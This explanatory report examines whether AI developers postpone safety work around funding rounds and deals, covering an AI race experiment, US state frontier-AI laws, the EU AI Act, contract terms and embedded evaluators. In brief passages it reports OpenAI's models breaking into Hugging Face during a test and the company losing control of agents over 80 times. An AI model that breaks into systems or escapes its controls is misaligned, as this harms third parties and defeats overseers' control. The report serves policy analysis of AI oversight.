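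The main estimate leaves out the year of the buyout because the company changed owners partway through it. The year-by-year figures include that year and show no clear change in injuries as the buyout approached. This is mild evidence against a general decline in safety while a deal is pending, but annual figures could easily miss a lapse of a few months.

Research on how listing shares affects a company's safety gives conflicting results. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that safety at US coal mines got worse under listed companies, mainly at the mines whose productivity rose most. But *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) found fewer injuries at listed companies than at comparable private ones, and linked this to closer attention from journalists and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at the listed companies than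 at the private ones. Anthropic's listing could therefore help or harm its safety work, depending partly on how closely outsiders watch it.

### An experiment with an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play competing technology companies online. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, matched in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and had a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it.

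The player in front at the end won a large prize but could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

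The rival's previous move was a much better predictor of a player's choice. A player whose rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round had roughly twice the odds of choosing Unsafe. If AI developers behave similarly, one company's decision to skip a safety review could lead others to skip theirs, and the harm would spread beyond the first company's users. Anthropic's promises to delay its most capable models already depend partly on what its competitors do.

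Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often than those in front, but this finding is less certain than the paper's title suggests. In the statistical analysis, the effect applied when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. It was barely significant when the researchers accounted for each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant when they didn't (p = 0.113). They had not planned this analysis in advance, so a result this close to the significance threshold could easily be due to chance.

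The game also left out harm to anyone but the players. A real developer that takes a risk endangers its users as well as itself, and it might take more risks than the players did because it doesn't suffer all of the harm. Or it might take fewer, because it has to protect its reputation and answer to regulators. Every player had a rival, too, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

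### Why nobody has measured deferral in AI deals

None of this research records when a company planned to do its safety work. A factory could report the same number of injuries whether it postponed training until after a sale, cancelled it or ran its machines faster. Players in the AI race could choose only Safe or Unsafe in each round, so they couldn't postpone safety work.

The people at risk also differ. When a worker is injured, the employer pays for part of the harm through insurance, lost production and higher wages for dangerous jobs. An AI developer may pay little when a user is harmed, so financial pressure could have a larger effect on AI safety than it had in these studies. The effect could also be smaller, because engineers can sometimes fix software for every user in a day.

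To measure deferral directly, a researcher would need to know when each developer decided it needed a safeguard, when it planned to finish the work, when it did finish, and when its deals began and closed. They would also need the same dates for similar work done when no deal was pending, which even full access to company records might not provide for the large developers.

Safety ratings don't fill the gap. For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 report, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Character.AI was not graded.

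These grades measure the level of a company's safety practices, not whether the work was on time. Suppose one developer ran outside tests in March as planned, while another planned the same tests for January but put them off until a funding round closed in May. By June both have run the tests, and an expert who sees only the results would have no reason to grade them differently. A third company that never promised any tests would get a lower grade without having deferred anything.

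Comparing successive editions gives only weak evidence of whether a company's safety work has slowed. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer reports. This could mean its safety work had slowed, but xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey, and the institute says it is hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. The institute also added two indicators and a new expert between the editions, which may have affected the rankings.

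The experts also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development, but that doesn't show that any of them missed a deadline. The grades also reflect the experts' judgment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the method penalizes companies that publish their models' weights.

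## What keeps safety work on schedule while a deal is open?

The main AI safety laws don't allow a developer to delay safety work until a deal closes, but they mostly cover the largest developers and the most extreme risks, so they would do little about a chatbot start-up that puts off an age check. A contract can require that kind of work if someone has a reason to enforce it, and an authority that must approve a deal can demand safety conditions before approving it. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, where they might notice a postponed safeguard, though both companies limit what they can see and publish.

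### State laws on frontier models

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed similar laws for developers of "frontier models". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that in New York the term means a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that New York copied from California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

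These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, California requires them to review it every year, and developers must publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. Pozza, Scott and White note that California allows 15 days for these incident reports, while New York allows 72 hours.

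Illinois requires an annual audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither of the other states has an equivalent. The framework and audit duties start a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
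| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. In all three states the attorney general enforces the law.

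### Which delays break these laws?

State laws turn some voluntary safety promises into legal duties, and an unfinished deal does not excuse a developer from them. For example, a large developer's framework might promise outside tests before every release. If the developer released a model in May but postponed the tests until a funding round closed in June, it would break New York's law once that law is in force, because developers must follow their frameworks as well as publish them (Davis Polk, 2026). California can also fine a large developer for departing from its own framework.

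The developer could stay within the law by rewriting the framework before it missed the tests. Under SB 53, it would then have to publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. Outsiders would at least learn when the promise had changed, which could be useful evidence if a deal closed soon afterwards.

Developers can't delay an incident report for a deal either, but the definition of an incident is narrow. While SB 53 was in the legislature, its supporters narrowed several categories to cover only incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. If someone stole a model's weights during merger talks and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer might not have to report the theft under SB 53.

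Postponing an age check wouldn't break any of the three laws unless the developer had put the check in its framework. The laws are about catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue has lighter duties even if it trains a frontier model, and one that builds its app on another company's model may have none. Ordinary consumer law can still apply. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to children and adults, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

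Even when a delay breaks the law, the public may not hear about it. The California Legislature exempted three kinds of records from the state's public records law: incident reports, employees' reports, and developers' assessments of risk from their internal use of models.

### Is a $1 million fine enough?

The hypothetical chatbot company saves $2.4 million on average by waiting to build its age check, and waiting costs it $1 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If a law like these did require the check, and a $1 million fine for waiting were certain, the company would still come out $0.4 million ahead by waiting. With a 50% chance of the fine, it would come out $0.9 million ahead on average.

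A second violation in New York or Illinois can bring a larger fine, of $3 million. With a fine that size, a company should expect to lose money by waiting if the chance of being fined is above about 47%. California's limit applies to each violation, so a company that broke several rules at once could also face several fines.

For the developers these laws cover, $1 million is very little money, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. At full capacity, Anthropic's computing agreements with SpaceX alone will cost $1 million about every 14 minutes. New York's legislature originally set the maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, but cut them to a tenth of those amounts before the law took effect.

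The fine probably deters a developer less than the other consequences of admitting that it broke its own framework. The admission gives plaintiffs evidence for their lawsuits, and the developer may have to tell investors. If it is in the middle of a deal, the other side could ask for a lower price.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has much larger fines. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI models apply to those with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

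As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2025 and gave the European Commission the power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even a 10% chance of a €15 million fine would cancel the chatbot company's gain from waiting.

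The Act requires developers to reduce risks whether or not they have promised to, so rewriting a framework is less useful for avoiding safety work. But its duties are general, and a developer and the Commission could disagree about whether a particular safeguard was needed in January or August. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses one process to cover the catastrophic risks regulated by California and the systemic risks regulated by the EU. The process applies to released models and some internal uses. A developer that runs its safety work this way would find it hard to postpone a test for one jurisdiction and not the other.

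### Terms that a contract could include

A licence contract binds nobody until the parties sign it, so it can't prevent a delay during the talks. To protect the age check between January and July, the chatbot company and its partner would need a short binding agreement at the start, much as companies sign a confidentiality agreement before they exchange documents. It might include these terms:

1. **A fixed date.** The company will put the age check into use for all accounts by 30 April, whether or not the talks continue, and will go on fixing its content filter every week.
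2. **Money set aside.** The partner will place $3 million with a third party to pay for the check. The offer lapses if work has not begun by 1 February, and the company keeps the check if the talks fail.
3. **Payment for results.** The third party will hold back the last $1 million until an independent tester confirms that the check works on a sample of teenage and adult accounts.
4. **A condition of closing.** The licence deal will not close until the tester has confirmed this.
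5. **A named person.** The head of trust and safety will run the project with a separate budget, will take no part in negotiating the deal and will stay for a year after closing.

The partner's money affects the company's decision most, because the company loses the offer if it waits. With the partner's $3 million, starting in January costs the company $1 million. Waiting costs it $2.6 million on average: $1.6 million for a safety check it may not need, plus $1 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Without the partner's money, the company saves an average of $1.4 million by waiting, so the partner would have to pay slightly more than that to make starting in January worthwhile. A partner may refuse to pay that much for something it expects to replace, and if the talks fail, the partner gets nothing for its money.

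The fixed date could fail because only the partner can enforce it. If the company misses the April deadline, the partner would have to sue or leave the deal over a safeguard it may not care about, and it would struggle to show that the delay had harmed it. A date can also be too early. Engineers who need seven months and have three may release a check that misjudges many adults.

Payment for results has a similar problem, since engineers may build a check that passes the test but works badly on real teenagers. The tester can reduce this risk by keeping the sample accounts secret and testing again after a few months.

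The two companies can agree to waive a condition of closing, even though it looks like the strictest term. By July the developer wants its money and the partner wants the technology, so they may well close the deal and promise to finish the safety check later. The condition is more useful if someone else, such as an insurer or a regulator, has to agree to the waiver.

The person named to keep safety work on schedule may leave or have no real authority. About 30 Character.AI employees went to Google with the company's founders, and a partner could hire the head of trust and safety in the same way. Keeping that person out of the negotiations avoids the position Mira Murati was in at OpenAI, where she oversaw the safety teams and also led the partnership with Microsoft.

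If the authorities must review the deal, the partner can still pay for work the company had already planned and receive progress reports, but the ban on gun-jumping prevents the partner from deciding which safeguards the company launches or when.

### Conditions that authorities attach to a deal

A government authority doesn't have the partner's reason to waive a condition. The best example is OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to turn its business into a company that could raise money more easily. It needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charitable assets.

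California at first asked OpenAI about money. In a letter of 6 December 2024, it asked about the restructuring plan, the transfer of assets and their value, according to CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). When California and Delaware approved the plan in late October 2025, their conditions also covered safety. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company and the power to appoint its directors. The foundation's safety committee can control safety procedures and halt a model's release, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

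Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, listed further conditions in a statement of no objection. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The chair of the safety and security committee sits on the foundation's board and can observe the company's board meetings but isn't a company director.

These conditions address deferral more directly than the state laws do. If managers wanted to postpone a safeguard until a funding round closed, directors who followed Delaware's terms could not approve the delay to benefit investors. The committee could hold back the model until the safeguard was ready, but it would have to know about the safeguard, and it depends on the company for much of its information. Experts told CalMatters that the for-profit company could still end up in charge in many ways.

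The conditions did not prevent OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. A power to halt releases has little effect on an unreleased model, but the committee's control over safety procedures could have covered the test.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, about a year after he approved its restructuring. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The reported claims don't blame a deal for the alleged failures. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has ruled on the claims.

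Bonta had more influence over OpenAI while it was waiting for his approval. Now he has to prove his case, and the standard penalties are small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court could count differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more. The US Environmental Protection Agency's penalties for late compliance have a similar aim.

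Most AI deals don't give an authority this kind of opening. OpenAI needed approval only because it had been a charity.

### Leniency for buyers

The US Justice Department encourages buyers to report crimes they discover at companies they have bought. Under a policy it announced in October 2023, it will normally not prosecute a buyer that reports the crime within six months of closing and fixes the problem within a year of closing. Prosecutors can extend both deadlines. A buyer that finds ongoing or imminent harm has to report it without waiting for the deadline.

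If buyers don't fear prosecution, sellers might put off fixing problems. A seller might reason that the buyer can safely clean up the problem after closing. The buyer might also pay more for a troubled company, so the seller would lose less money by leaving the problem alone.

The policy probably has the opposite effect on most sellers, because it gives the buyer a strong reason to look for crimes and report them. The leniency mainly benefits the buyer, and the executives who committed the crime can still go to prison. In 2025 the department declined to prosecute White Deer, a private equity firm that had reported sanctions violations at Unicat, a catalyst maker it had bought. Unicat still had to forfeit about $3.3 million, and its former chief executive pleaded guilty.

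If the buyer gets leniency for reporting, exposure becomes more likely, so a seller in Yahoo's position has less to gain from silence. The policy does less to deter shareholders who have sold their shares and left, unless the contract lets the buyer reclaim part of the price.

The policy has limited relevance to AI because it applies to crimes, and postponing an age check usually isn't one. A licence-and-hire deal may also fall outside it, because the partner doesn't buy the company. An AI regulator could adopt a similar rule for safety work, but it would need to keep the exception for ongoing harm. Otherwise the chatbot company's teenage users could wait through six months of talks and another year of repairs for the age check.

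### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic gave company hardware, office space and access to internal systems to six employees of the nonprofit METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except that they can't see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public.

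Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators know about a company's systems and what the company knows. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less, and SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much the redactions can matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence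 shows.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, which is close to checking for deferral. With the access of a risk assessment team, METR could plausibly find a plan that set a date for a security upgrade and a later version that changed the date. It would have more trouble finding out why, because lawyers write or review much of what a company says during a deal and their advice is usually privileged. METR could not see a memo in which lawyers told managers to change nothing before the share sale.

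### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. Each of the four organizations has a separate task:

- **Apollo Research** studies whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months.
- **METR** looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
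- **Transluce** reviews the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire** analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Assessors have much less than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

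OpenAI also has some control over what the assessors publish. It can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes two protections. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and the foundation's safety committee, which can halt a release, will receive the full report.

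Publication can also be late. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use. But if a funding round were due to close in three weeks, a month's delay would mean the public learned about the problem after the round had closed. Investors might learn of it earlier, as SoftBank did at Uber.

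These assessors would probably notice a postponed safeguard only by accident. The newsletter writer Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo's team might hear about a delay from an employee, but it couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or the team found independent proof. It could at least say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Transluce's next project, planned for early 2027, looks more promising because it would include information on how test results affect decisions to release models.

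Evaluators may also lack independence, because the companies they assess choose them. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. An evaluator that might be sold to the company it assesses has a financial reason not to jeopardize the sale. Illinois will require auditors to have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, but those audits don't begin until 2028.

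An evaluator could detect many delays without seeing any information about the deal. It would need a list of the safeguards the developer had planned before the talks began, with their due dates, and permission to check the list again after the deal closes. If a safeguard had moved from March to August, the evaluator could easily spot the delay and ask the managers why.
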